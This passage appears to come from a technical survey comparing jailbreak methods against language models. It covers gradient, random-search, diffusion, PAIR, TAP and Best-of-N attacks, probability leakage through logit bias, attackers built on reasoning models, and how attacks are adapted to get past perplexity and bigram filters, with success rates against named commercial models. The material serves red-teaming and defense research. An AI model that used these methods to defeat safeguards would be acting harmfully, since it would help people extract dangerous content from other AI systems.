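The clearest advantage of searching without gradients is still the wider choice of surrogate models for transfer attacks. With Llama-2, Vicuna and Qwen as surrogates, and up to 20 prompts per request, RAILS succeeded on 82.9 percent of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2 percent to Gemini Pro 1.5 and 12.2 percent to GPT-4 Turbo. Replacing Llama-2 with Llama-3 raised the rate on GPT-4 Turbo to 22.0 percent but lowered it on the other two closed models. All three date from 2023 and 2024.

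*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* replaces the gradient's shortlist with suggestions from a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing words anywhere in a text. The attack starts with 80 blanks. At each step, the diffusion model suggests words that would fit at some of the positions and temporarily fills any remaining blanks. The attack then uses the target model's output probabilities to choose which suggestion to keep. With the published settings, it tests about 64 candidates per step, or about 51,000 over the maximum of 800 steps.

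The researchers tested it on 48 JailbreakBench requests with the HarmBench classifier as the judge.

| Model | GCG | *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.8% | 97.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.1% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | 4.2% | 70.8% |

GCG was at a disadvantage because each attack had at most an hour and the models were compressed. Without compression, its success rate on Llama-3-8B was 25 percent instead of 0. The diffusion attack also used other language models to choose its final prompt from a pool of candidates, much as RAILS does. Its average time per request ranged from 5 minutes on Mistral to 37 minutes on Llama-3-70B.

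The diffusion attack produces prompts that read like ordinary text. A filter that blocks prompts with unusually high perplexity stopped every GCG attack but didn't lower the diffusion attack's success rate on any model.

The attack still depends on the target's probabilities. It elicited the target phrase from Llama-3-8B 100 percent of the time when it picked suggestions by score, but never when it picked them at random. The researchers did not test closed models. The attack needs the probability of any phrase the attacker chooses, and many providers don't offer that.

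### When a provider hides probabilities

According to *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), in early 2024 Cohere's text-generation API returned probabilities for the whole vocabulary, OpenAI's chat API returned them for the five most likely tokens, and Anthropic's API returned none.

A short list of probabilities often leaves out "Sure", because a model that is about to refuse gives it a very low probability. However, OpenAI also offered logit bias, a setting that lets users make a chosen token more or less likely. By sending the same prompt with and without a bias of b, Sitawarin and colleagues could calculate the missing probability:

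p(Sure) = p(top) × [p′(Sure) / p′(top)] × e⁻ᵇ

Here p(top) is the probability of the most likely token, and p′ marks probabilities with the bias applied. Suppose p(top) is 90 percent. A bias of 10 raises "Sure" to 95.7 percent and lowers the top token to 3.9 percent. The formula gives 0.9 × 24.5 / 22,026, so the hidden probability of "Sure" is about 0.1 percent.

Computing a full loss this way takes two queries for each token of the target. With 18-token targets and 32 candidates per step, a budget of 25,000 queries would allow only 21 steps. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore dropped a candidate as soon as the model's reply departed from the target.

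OpenAI closed this route in March 2024 by stopping logit bias from affecting the probabilities it returned, apparently in response to a different attack. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) reports that OpenAI made the change after learning that outsiders could combine the two features to extract information about the model.

Attackers can use logit bias to get a score even when an API shows no probabilities. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) describes a method that finds the smallest bias that makes a given token the model's top choice. A less likely token needs a larger bias, so the size of the bias reveals the token's probability. The method searches by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, and finding a bias between 0 and 32 to within 0.125 takes eight queries. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) reports that this still worked on OpenAI's API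 in May 2024 but made attacks significantly more expensive.

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) concludes that removing logit bias would work better than hiding probabilities, because there was no known way to recover the full probabilities without logit bias. But customers use logit bias for ordinary purposes, such as blocking unwanted words.

Random search needs far fewer than the full set of output probabilities. Andriushchenko and colleagues used only the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, which OpenAI was returning by then, and could usually get "Sure" onto that list by rewording the prompt. They jailbroke a May 2024 version of GPT-4o after OpenAI had restricted logit bias.

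Random variation in the returned probabilities caused more trouble. When the researchers sent GPT-4 Turbo the same prompt 1,000 times with randomness switched off, the probability of the top token still ranged from roughly 52 to 58 percent. Variation of this size can look like an improvement during a search.

Fine-tuning services could also leak a score if they report the loss on examples a customer submits. An attacker who sees only text can have another language model grade the replies, which gives a rougher score.

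Hiding probabilities also doesn't stop attackers from reusing suffixes computed on other models. Anthropic returned no probabilities for its Claude models, so Andriushchenko and colleagues optimized a suffix on GPT-4 and reused it. On Claude 3 Sonnet, the framing text alone succeeded on 2 percent of requests in a single try, and adding the suffix raised this to 86 percent. On Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus, the suffix failed on every request, even with 100 tries.

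Those two models were vulnerable to another feature of Anthropic's API at the time, which let users supply the opening words of a reply. Used with the framing text, it gave a success rate of 100 percent on every Claude model tested, with no search at all. (On Claude 2.1 this took up to 100 tries per request, and GPT-4 wrongly labeled about 20 percent of the replies as successes.)

### How many queries gradients save

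Sitawarin and colleagues tested how much the gradient contributes by replacing gradient-selected candidates with random ones in their improved version of GCG. They ran both versions on 50 AdvBench requests against Llama-2-7B, with 512 candidates per step, and counted an attack as successful when the model output the target phrase exactly.

| Attack | Candidates tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
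| Original GCG | 512,000 | 56% |
| Improved GCG with gradients | 256,000 | 80% |
| Improved GCG with gradients | 512,000 | 94% |
| Improved GCG with random candidates | 512,000 | 78% |

The random version needed about twice as many tests as the gradient version to reach roughly the same success rate. With equal numbers of tests, the gradient version succeeded on eight more requests, a difference of 16 percentage points. A formatting fix made a slightly larger difference. Llama-2 is very likely to begin its replies with a space, and adding one to the target raised the original GCG's success rate from 56 to 76 percent.

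In the RAILS experiments, gradients made no measurable difference to the success rate. The bare version of RAILS and GCG, which uses gradients, each tested about 250,000 candidates against Llama-2-7B. RAILS succeeded 42 percent of the time (±4 points) and GCG 45 percent (±5 points). This test counted harmful replies instead of exact phrases. Gradients may help an attack produce the target phrase more often without making the rest of the reply more harmful.

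Guidance seems to matter more when queries are scarce. With a limit of 25,000 queries per request, random search succeeded on 26 percent of requests against Llama-2-7B, by human judgment. A version guided by a surrogate, Vicuna-7B, succeeded on 48 percent. The surrogate supplied gradients and also filtered out weak candidates before they reached the target, so the improvement can't be attributed to gradients alone. The guided attack also cost more, at an estimated $1.54 per successful jailbreak compared with $0.60, because the attacker had to run the surrogate.

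Attackers can also shortlist tokens without using gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues won a 2024 competition to find trigger phrases that the organizers had planted in five versions of Llama-2-7B. Searching the whole vocabulary of 32,001 tokens was inefficient, so they used their access to the weights to compare the models' embedding tables. This narrowed the search to between 33 and 62 tokens for four of the models and 480 for the fifth, and random search then worked well.

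Different shortlists can also complement each other. In the feature-finding experiments in *ADAPT*, GCG did better than a gradient-free search on 56.4 percent of features. A method that combined gradients with a language model's suggestions did better than GCG on 70.4 percent.

Using the gradient is worthwhile for an attacker who has the weights even if it saves only a few queries, because computing it adds less than 1 percent to the computation in a GCG step. Tests on Llama-2-7B suggest that an attacker who has only scores needs anywhere from no extra queries to about twice as many, as long as the provider allows hundreds of thousands.

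## Language models as attackers

When a provider returns only text, an attacker has no numerical score to guide a random search. A refusal usually reads the same however close the model came to complying, so it rarely shows whether a random token swap helped. Some text-only attacks therefore use a second language model, which takes each refusal as input and writes a new prompt. Others make a very large number of varied attempts.

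### PAIR and TAP

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). It uses an attacker model, the target and a judge:

1. The attacker model writes a prompt.
2. The target replies.
3. The judge labels the reply as a jailbreak or a failure.
4. After a failure, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the label, and writes another prompt.

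Suppose the target refuses to write haikus and responds that it only helps with schoolwork. The attacker model can use that explanation to write a new prompt requesting a haiku for a poetry lesson. The target receives only the newest prompt, so every attempt starts a new conversation.

PAIR normally runs 30 of these loops in parallel for up to three rounds each, for a total of at most 90 queries. Most successes came in the first or second round, which suggests that starting many fresh attempts mattered more than refining each one at length.

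TAP keeps the attacker model and the judge but searches a tree of prompts. In *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), the attacker model writes four variations of each surviving prompt. The judge discards those that have drifted from the original request before they are sent to the target, which saves queries. The target answers the rest, the judge scores the replies, and the ten best prompts go on to the next round. The search ends at the first success or after ten rounds.

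Branching and the off-topic check both helped on GPT-4 Turbo. The full method succeeded on 84 percent of requests and used an average of 22.5 queries. Without the off-topic check, it succeeded on 72 percent and used an average of 55.4. Without branching, it succeeded on 48 percent, even though the researchers ran that version 40 times per request.

The table shows their results on 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge.

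| Model | TAP: success rate | TAP: average queries | PAIR: success rate | PAIR: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 23.1 | 56% | 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |

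Whether GCG outperforms language-model attacks on Llama-2, and by how much, depends on the test. Mehrotra and colleagues list GCG's success rate as 98 percent on Vicuna and 54 percent on Llama-2, with 256,000 queries per request. Both language-model attacks nearly always failed on Llama-2, so gradients seem to have made a large difference in that comparison. However, the GCG figures come from the PAIR paper, whose main table reports only 2 percent for GCG and 4 percent for PAIR on Llama-2, using different requests and a different judge.

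PAIR's advantage over GCG is also much smaller in running time than in queries. On Vicuna, Chao and colleagues needed an average of 10 queries per success with PAIR, while GCG used 256,000, or 25,600 times as many. But PAIR took 34 seconds and GCG took 1.8 hours, about 190 times as long. One reason is that a GCG query only computes the loss on a short target, while a PAIR query produces a full reply and also involves two other models.

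PAIR's average query count also excludes failed requests. On GPT-4, PAIR succeeded on 48 of 100 requests, with an average of 23.7 queries each. If the 52 failures used all 90 queries, the attack made about 121 queries for every request it jailbroke. That is still far fewer than GCG uses, and the attacker doesn't need powerful hardware.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N needs no attacker model. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent the same request repeatedly with random changes to its spelling and capitalization, and a classifier checked each reply. The attack stops at the first harmful reply or after N attempts, and earlier replies do not affect later attempts.

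The attack succeeded on 89 percent of 159 HarmBench requests against GPT-4o and 78 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with up to 10,000 attempts per request. A single plain request to Claude succeeded 0.6 percent of the time. The researchers read every reply that the classifier flagged, to remove false positives.

Repetition alone doesn't explain these rates, because at 500 attempts the varied prompts succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as the unchanged request on three closed models. A smaller run, with up to 100 attempts per request, cost only $9 on GPT-4o and jailbroke half of the requests.

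### What ten times more attempts buys

Hughes and colleagues found that success rises with the number of attempts roughly according to a power law:

−log S = a · N⁻ᵇ

Here S is the share of requests jailbroken within N attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. For example, published results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet include success rates of 41 percent at 100 attempts and 78 percent at 10,000. With 100 times as many attempts, −log S fell from 0.89 to 0.25, a factor of 3.6. Ten times as many attempts should divide it by the square root of 3.6, or about 1.9, which makes b about 0.28 and a about 3.2.

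| Attempts per request | Success rate | Requests that still resist | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | 59% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 62% | 38% | Formula |
| 10,000 | 78% | 22% | Measured |
| 100,000 | 88% | 12% | Formula |

Increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 1,000 raises the success rate by 21 percentage points. Going to 10,000 adds another 16 points, and going to 100,000 adds 10 more. At high success rates, each tenfold increase nearly halves the share of requests for which the attack still fails.

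Success grows this slowly because some requests are much harder than others. If every request had the same chance of success per attempt, about 0.5 percent, then 41 percent would succeed within 100 attempts and over 99 percent within 1,000. In practice, the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain. According to *Escaping Alignment* (2026), earlier work showed that averaging over unequal success rates produces power laws or curves close to them.

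The same paper argues that Best-of-N doesn't follow a clean power law, so the 100,000 row is a rough extrapolation. The formula has predicted well over shorter ranges. Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the final success rates, at 7,200 or 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. It tended to underestimate the rate for the models that were easiest to jailbreak.

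More attempts help only if they differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the variation has to come from the prompt or from randomness in the target or its defenses. If an attacker sends one fixed prompt to a model that always gives the same reply, 10,000 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. The paper recommends reporting the number of distinct replies to each request.

### Rankings under an equal budget of calls

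The original success rates of PAIR and Best-of-N cannot be compared, because PAIR's was measured with 90 queries and Best-of-N's with 10,000. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave 11 text-only attacks the same maximum number of calls to the target. It counted every reply the target generated as a call, including refusals, replies from an attack's warm-up phase, and each reply in a batch. It counted calls to the attacker model separately.

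The tests used 200 HarmBench requests on five models, with Llama Guard 4 as the judge and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as the attacker. The table shows five of the attacks with a limit of 100 calls. ReNeLLM has a language model reword the request and then places it in a prepared scenario. CodeAttack tries eight handwritten templates and then stops.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o | Average of five models | Average calls used |
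|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| CodeAttack | 95.5% | 89.0% | 90.7% | At most 8 |
| Best-of-N | 96.0% | 54.5% | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| TAP | 91.5% | 85.0% | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 78.5% | 60.8% | 47.8 |

The ranking of attacks depends on how many calls they are allowed. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5 to 43.5 percent after five calls, but Best-of-N was ahead after 100. The ranking also depends on the target, since TAP easily beat Best-of-N on GPT-4o but did worse on average across targets. Eight ready-made templates did better than most of the automated searches.

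To test attacks on newer closed models, He and colleagues allowed 20 calls for each of 100 JailbreakBench requests and had GPT-4o judge the replies. They also tested their own attack, ReCode, which combines parts of existing attacks.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReCode | 85% | 80% | 46% |

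Most of the older attacks were far weaker here, partly because of the smaller budget and different judge. ReCode's results show that these models were still vulnerable to a new combination of known methods.

A budget of calls reflects the limits that providers set, but it leaves out the length of the prompts and replies, the price of each call, and the time people spend writing templates such as CodeAttack's. The shared budget also excludes calls to the attacker model, which on GPT-5 averaged 26 per request for ReNeLLM and 7 for ReCode. The study didn't cover attacks that unfold over a conversation.

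### Reasoning models as attackers

In PAIR and TAP, the researchers write the search procedure and the attacker model writes the prompts. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) left the planning to the attacker as well. They gave a harmful goal and general instructions to each of four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each attacker then held a ten-turn conversation with a target that could see the whole exchange but not the attacker's private notes.

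The experiment paired the four attackers with nine targets on 70 goals, which produced 25,200 replies. Three language models scored each reply from 0 to 5. A reply counted as a jailbreak only if its average score was 5, the score for detailed and usable harmful instructions.

The attackers achieved 68 of the 70 goals, an overall success rate of 97.14 percent. A goal counted as achieved if any attacker got a top-scoring reply from any target at any turn, so each goal had 360 chances. The rates for individual targets, with all four attackers combined, are more informative. They ranged from 2.86 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3, with o4-mini at 34.29 percent and GPT-4o at 61.43 percent.

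When the researchers sent the same requests directly to the targets, no target gave a top-scoring reply to more than 4.28 percent of them. But that control allowed only one try, while the attackers had 40 turns with each target.

Reasoning seems to help the attacker, but the evidence is limited. When DeepSeek-V3, a model without this kind of reasoning, was the attacker on a subset of the goals, only 4 of 900 replies (0.44 percent) got the top score. In the main experiment, between 2.31 and 7.89 percent of replies did, depending on the type of request. But one of the four reasoning models, Qwen3 235B, achieved only 12.86 percent of the goals across all targets. It often revealed its plan to the target or confused its own role with the target's.

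Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning models make jailbreaking cheap and accessible to non-experts. Their attacker models needed no special training, unlike attackers trained through reinforcement learning. But they needed detailed instructions, including suggested ways to persuade the target, and seemed unable to succeed when simply told to jailbreak it. A non-expert would therefore depend on someone else to write and share those instructions.

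### Readable prompts and gibberish strings

The prompts that language models write are readable, which makes them harder to filter out than GCG's gibberish suffixes. When Chao and colleagues tested a perplexity filter, it reduced PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 88 to 81 percent and GCG's from 56 to 3 percent. When they tested SmoothLLM, a defense that randomly alters some of the characters in a prompt, PAIR's success rate fell to 39 percent and GCG's to 5 percent. Changing a few characters can disable a suffix that depends on exact tokens but leaves the meaning of a sentence intact.

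Like other plain-language attacks, PAIR's prompts usually transferred to other models better than GCG's did. Of the PAIR prompts that jailbroke Vicuna, 27 percent also worked on GPT-4, compared with 4 percent of GCG's. GPT-3.5 was an exception, on which 57 percent of GCG's prompts worked and 52 percent of PAIR's.

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) found a similar pattern on newer models. They allowed 15 queries per request for suffixes computed on other models and 80 for attacks that use a language model. The table includes plain repetition of the request at each query budget.

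| Attack | Queries allowed | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repetition | 15 | 7% | 5% |
| Transferred GCG suffixes | 15 | 15% | 2% |
| Plain repetition | 80 | 11% | 9% |
| TAP | 80 | 36% | 17% |
| ReNeLLM | 80 | 87% | 12% |

The larger budget improved plain repetition by only four points on each model, so it probably doesn't explain most of the language-model attacks' lead on GPT-4o. On Claude Sonnet 4, the transferred suffixes did no better than plain repetition.

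People can also adapt a readable prompt by hand, inserting a different request or rewording a phrase that seems to trigger refusals, without running another search. Best-of-N's prompts are less useful for this, even though they usually look like badly typed English. When Hughes and colleagues resent the winning text prompts at the same randomness setting, on average only 30 percent of the replies were harmful.

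Readable attacks can stop working too, because developers can train models to recognize them. In the CASCADE experiments, simply repeating the request worked more often than three well-known templates that assign the model a persona, which never succeeded on GPT-4o and succeeded on at most 1 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### The DeepSeek-V4-Pro test

A known prompt can also still work on a different model. In May 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published an evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that the model refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks or terrorism, but that three attacks requiring little skill succeeded on 98 to 100 percent of requests in every area.

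The simplest attack reused a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes of the attacker's time. The other two took about 45 and 150 minutes to develop, and each had an overall success rate of 99.6 percent. All three worked through DeepSeek's ordinary API. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

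A gradient attack on a downloaded copy of the model could raise these success rates by at most two percentage points. It would also need enough hardware to run the model, while the public jailbreak needed only an API account. DeepSeek can't fix the problem in copies that people have already downloaded.

Some models are much harder to jailbreak than others. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four closed models with a program that automatically recombines parts of known jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker using this program would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area. The estimate for xAI's Grok 4.5 was $58 across all areas and $24 for cyberattacks alone, and the estimate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than $300. The program found no universal jailbreak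 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

These figures are for an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, expert help multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, so the two strongest models could still be vulnerable to untested methods. Gradients could help most on models like these, but their developers keep the weights private, and the test can't show whether a gradient search would find a jailbreak for less.

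## Five attacks compared on the same models

Published success rates usually come from different models, requests and judges, so it is hard to tell which attack is better. Boreiko and colleagues removed many of these differences by running five attacks on ten open models with the same 300 HarmBench requests and the same HarmBench classifier as judge. They also counted the FLOPs of every model that took part in an attack.

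GCG was the only attack of the five that used gradients. Random search used output probabilities and its usual framing text. PAIR used Mixtral-8x7B to rewrite the requests. AutoDAN evolves human-written jailbreaks, keeping the versions that lower the target's loss. BEAST adds tokens to which a language model assigns high probability, one at a time, and keeps the 15 suffixes with the lowest loss at each step.

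Every model had the safety-focused system prompt that Meta wrote for Llama-2. The attacker couldn't remove this prompt or supply the opening words of the reply.

### Filters that reject improbable text

GCG suffixes look like gibberish, so a provider can try to block them by measuring how improbable a prompt is. The usual measure is perplexity, the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities that a language model gives the tokens in a text. A perplexity of 40 means that each token is, on average, about as hard to predict as a choice among 40 equally likely tokens.

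Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested perplexity filters soon after GCG appeared. They set the threshold just high enough to let every plain AdvBench request through. On each of five models, at most 1 percent of GCG attacks passed. The filter also blocked about 6 percent of ordinary prompts when it scored the whole prompt, and about 9 percent when it scored ten tokens at a time.

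They then tried to adapt GCG by adding perplexity to its loss:

L = (1 − α) · L(target) + α · L(perplexity)

With α at 0.1, almost every attack passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20 percent passed the ten-token filter. With larger values of α, the attack did worse than sending the plain request. Jain and colleagues concluded that the text optimizers of the time were too weak to meet both goals.

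Boreiko and colleagues built a simpler filter that needs no neural network. It uses counts of token pairs, called bigrams, from about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The probability that token b follows token a is

P(b | a) = (number of times "a b" occurs) / (number of times a occurs)

The filter adds one to each count so that a pair it has never seen gets a very low probability instead of zero. It then computes the perplexity of every run of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs:

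perplexity = [1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈ | w₇)]^(1/7)

In an example with invented probabilities, "a" follows "write" one time in 4 and "poem" follows "a" one time in 400, so the perplexity of "write a poem" is the square root of 4 × 400, or 40. If "lamp" follows "write" and "verse" follows "lamp" one time in 100,000 each, the perplexity of "write lamp verse" is 100,000. The filter rejects a prompt if any run of eight tokens has a perplexity above 38,276. In ordinary text, 99.9 percent of runs fall below that threshold.

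An attack can still use some very unusual pairs. If six of the seven pairs each have a probability of 1 in 100 and the last has a probability of 1 in a billion, the perplexity is only 1,000.

This filter gives a prompt the same score whichever model it protects, and anyone can look up which pairs caused a rejection. Its main weakness is handling languages other than English. It rejected one of the 300 HarmBench requests in English, but 29 percent of them in German and 69 percent in Finnish.

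### How the filter changed the results

Boreiko and colleagues adapted each attack to the filter. GCG shortlisted only tokens that kept the prompt under the threshold. Random search drew on the 100,000 most common pairs and kept a change only if it improved the score and passed the filter. Before starting, it randomly changed any part of its initial text that failed. The other three attacks discarded prompts that failed and generated more.

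The table gives the average success rates on the ten models.

| Attack | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(The paper prints 9 percent for the original GCG with the filter, but its ten results average 0.9 percent.)

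The filter stopped nearly all unadapted GCG and random-search attacks, so a tester would have ranked them last. After adaptation, these attacks again had the two highest averages, which contradicts the earlier conclusion that such attacks can't get past a perplexity filter.

The two filters also differ in strictness. The filter that defeated the adapted GCG in 2023 blocked nearly one ordinary prompt in ten, while the bigram filter let 99.9 percent of ordinary text through. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened the bigram filter to let 95 percent through, the adapted random search succeeded on no more than 25 percent of requests against Llama-2-7B. A stricter filter can therefore stop many of these attacks, but it also blocks more ordinary prompts.

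### Differences between models

The averages hide large differences between models. These are the success rates without the filter:

| Model | Random search | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | BEAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82% | 36% | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 96% | 28% | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95% | 9% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 10% | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 95% | 1% | 3% | 2% | 14% |
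| Llama-3.2-3B | 94% | 24% | 5% | 15% | 14% |
| Gemma-7B | 46% | 14% | 15% | 9% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 94% | 32% | 61% | 27% | 10% |
| Starling-7B-alpha | 96% | 61% | 69% | 51% | 16% |
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 70% | 67% | 19% | 32% |

Random search had the highest success rate on all ten models, although its rate on Gemma-7B was only 46 percent. On Llama-3-8B, it succeeded on 95 percent of requests, while GCG succeeded on 9 percent. A tester who used only GCG would have concluded that Llama-3-8B was fairly secure.

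Boreiko and colleagues conclude that GCG and random search are much stronger than attacks that write fluent text, but GCG's advantage depends on the model. On the six Llama models, GCG averaged 18 percent and AutoDAN between 2 and 3 percent. On the other four, GCG averaged 44 percent and AutoDAN 53 percent. GCG's overall lead over AutoDAN therefore comes from the Llama models, which make up most of the sample.

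Random search's high success rate shows that an attacker can jailbreak these models without gradients. But the two attacks differ in several other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that gradients are useless.

### How much compute random search used

Boreiko and colleagues rank random search first for both success and computation. They give exact figures for its compute on the first 50 requests against Llama-2-7B:

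| Filter | Success rate | Median FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Bigram | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Llama-2's own perplexity, in short runs of tokens | 62% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ |

Filtering by the model's own perplexity stopped no more attacks than the bigram filter but made each attack take about 4.5 times as much compute. Boreiko and colleagues argue that a defense of this kind only looks strong because testing it takes so much compute. The extra compute could still deter some attackers, though it is small in absolute terms. A chip performing 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 40 minutes per attack instead of 9.

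By the earlier estimate, a full GCG run takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, roughly ten times the median for random search without a filter. GCG can stop early, so this figure is close to its maximum compute rather than its typical compute. The figures for random search leave out the work of preparing its framing text and starting suffix. Boreiko and colleagues add that ready-made text may soon stop working because developers can train new models to refuse it.

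### Other differences between GCG and random search

The most important difference between random search and GCG is the framing text, since GCG adds only a suffix. On Vicuna-13B, nearly all the suffixes from random search used the same small set of token pairs, so little searching was needed. This fits the earlier finding that the framing text alone jailbreaks this model on 98 percent of requests.

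However, the framing text can't fully explain the results on Llama-3-8B, where Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the text never worked without the search. AutoDAN also starts from human-written text, yet it almost always failed on the Llama models. The framing text and the search seem to work especially well together, and GCG might benefit from the same text.

The attacks also had different limits:

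| Setting | GCG | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized tokens | 20 | 25 |
| Maximum steps | 500 | 100,000 |
| Candidates per step | 512 | 1 |
| Stops early when | The loss on the target phrase reaches 0.05 | The probability of the target token exceeds 99% |

GCG could test up to 256,000 candidates, compared with 100,000 for random search, so fewer tests don't explain GCG's lower success. But random search had more chances at the end, when the researchers took up to ten prompts from different points in each run and had the judge assess the replies. They describe no such step for GCG. A similar step accounted for most of RAILS's gain on Llama-2-7B.

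GCG might also do better if it used its computation differently. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) argues that one long greedy search can miss promising suffixes, and that the last suffix is often not the best one found. It proposes running many short searches and continuing only the most promising ones.

Boreiko and colleagues noticed that generating replies in batches at lower numerical precision significantly reduced the success of attacks that optimize individual tokens. PAIR's prompts may be less sensitive to this because they don't depend on exact tokens.

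The system prompt can have an even larger effect. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* reports tests of fixed attacks on models with different system prompts, which assigned personality traits and did not mention safety. On Llama-2-7B, one prompt raised the success rate of the random-search attack from 2 to 58 percent. On Llama-3.1-8B, another lowered AutoDAN's success rate from 54 to 2 percent.

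Those results also differ sharply from the five-attack comparison. There, random search succeeded on 82 percent of requests against Llama-2-7B, and AutoDAN succeeded on 2 percent against Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies used different requests, judges and default system prompts, and probably ran random search differently. Using one system prompt for every model makes the comparison more consistent, but the ranking of attacks could change with another prompt.

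### Earlier and later comparisons

HarmBench (2024) was an earlier attempt to compare many attacks and models in one framework. Boreiko and colleagues call it the most comprehensive existing benchmark. They reused its code and stopping rules for GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, and added the FLOP counts and the attacks adapted to a filter.

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* collects success rates from HarmBench and other earlier work. GCG succeeds more often than PAIR on Llama-2-7B (43.9 versus 9.8 percent) but less often on Llama-3-8B (9.0 versus 24.4 percent). However, Boreiko and colleagues measured only 2 percent for PAIR on Llama-3-8B. These rates come from separate experiments, so they don't establish which attack is better.

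In more recent prompt injection tests by Hofer and colleagues, universal TAP attacks, which used prompts written by GPT-5, succeeded against Qwen3-4B 45.2 percent of the time, compared with 24.1 percent for universal GCG attacks. A universal TAP run took 2.4 hours on one chip and a universal GCG run took 21.9 hours, but the TAP time doesn't include GPT-5's computation on OpenAI's servers.

Changing the attacker model reversed that ranking. When the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote the prompts instead, universal TAP succeeded only 10.7 percent of the time, less than half as often as GCG. PAIR's low scores in the five-attack comparison may therefore be due as much to its attacker model, Mixtral-8x7B, released in 2023, as to the method.

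*Claudini* (2026) gives a better idea of how much gradient attacks differ. It compares 33 published attacks, including some without gradients, at equal FLOPs and suffix lengths. One test used OpenAI's safety classifier GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B and counted a success when a suffix made it label a harmful request as safe. The researchers tested each method on 40 harmful requests, allowing 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per attack. Three attacks that build on GCG succeeded on 48, 40 and 30 percent of the requests.

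Settings also affect how well an attack works. On a separate task, an automatic search for better settings cut one gradient attack's average loss on new targets from 4.02 to 2.45. Boreiko and colleagues ran GCG with its standard 2023 settings, so its 28 percent average is not an upper limit for gradient attacks.

### Tests that change only the gradient

Researchers can measure what the gradient contributes by running GCG twice and changing only how it picks candidates. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) did this for prompt injection, following the test procedure for two defenses that train a model to ignore instructions in its data. The attack had to make the model print the word "Hacked".

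Both versions started from the same 20 random tokens and tested 512 candidates in each of 500 steps. One took candidates from the gradient's shortlists, and the other from shortlists of random tokens. The researchers used 50 examples, with up to five starting points for each, and compared the lowest loss each version reached.

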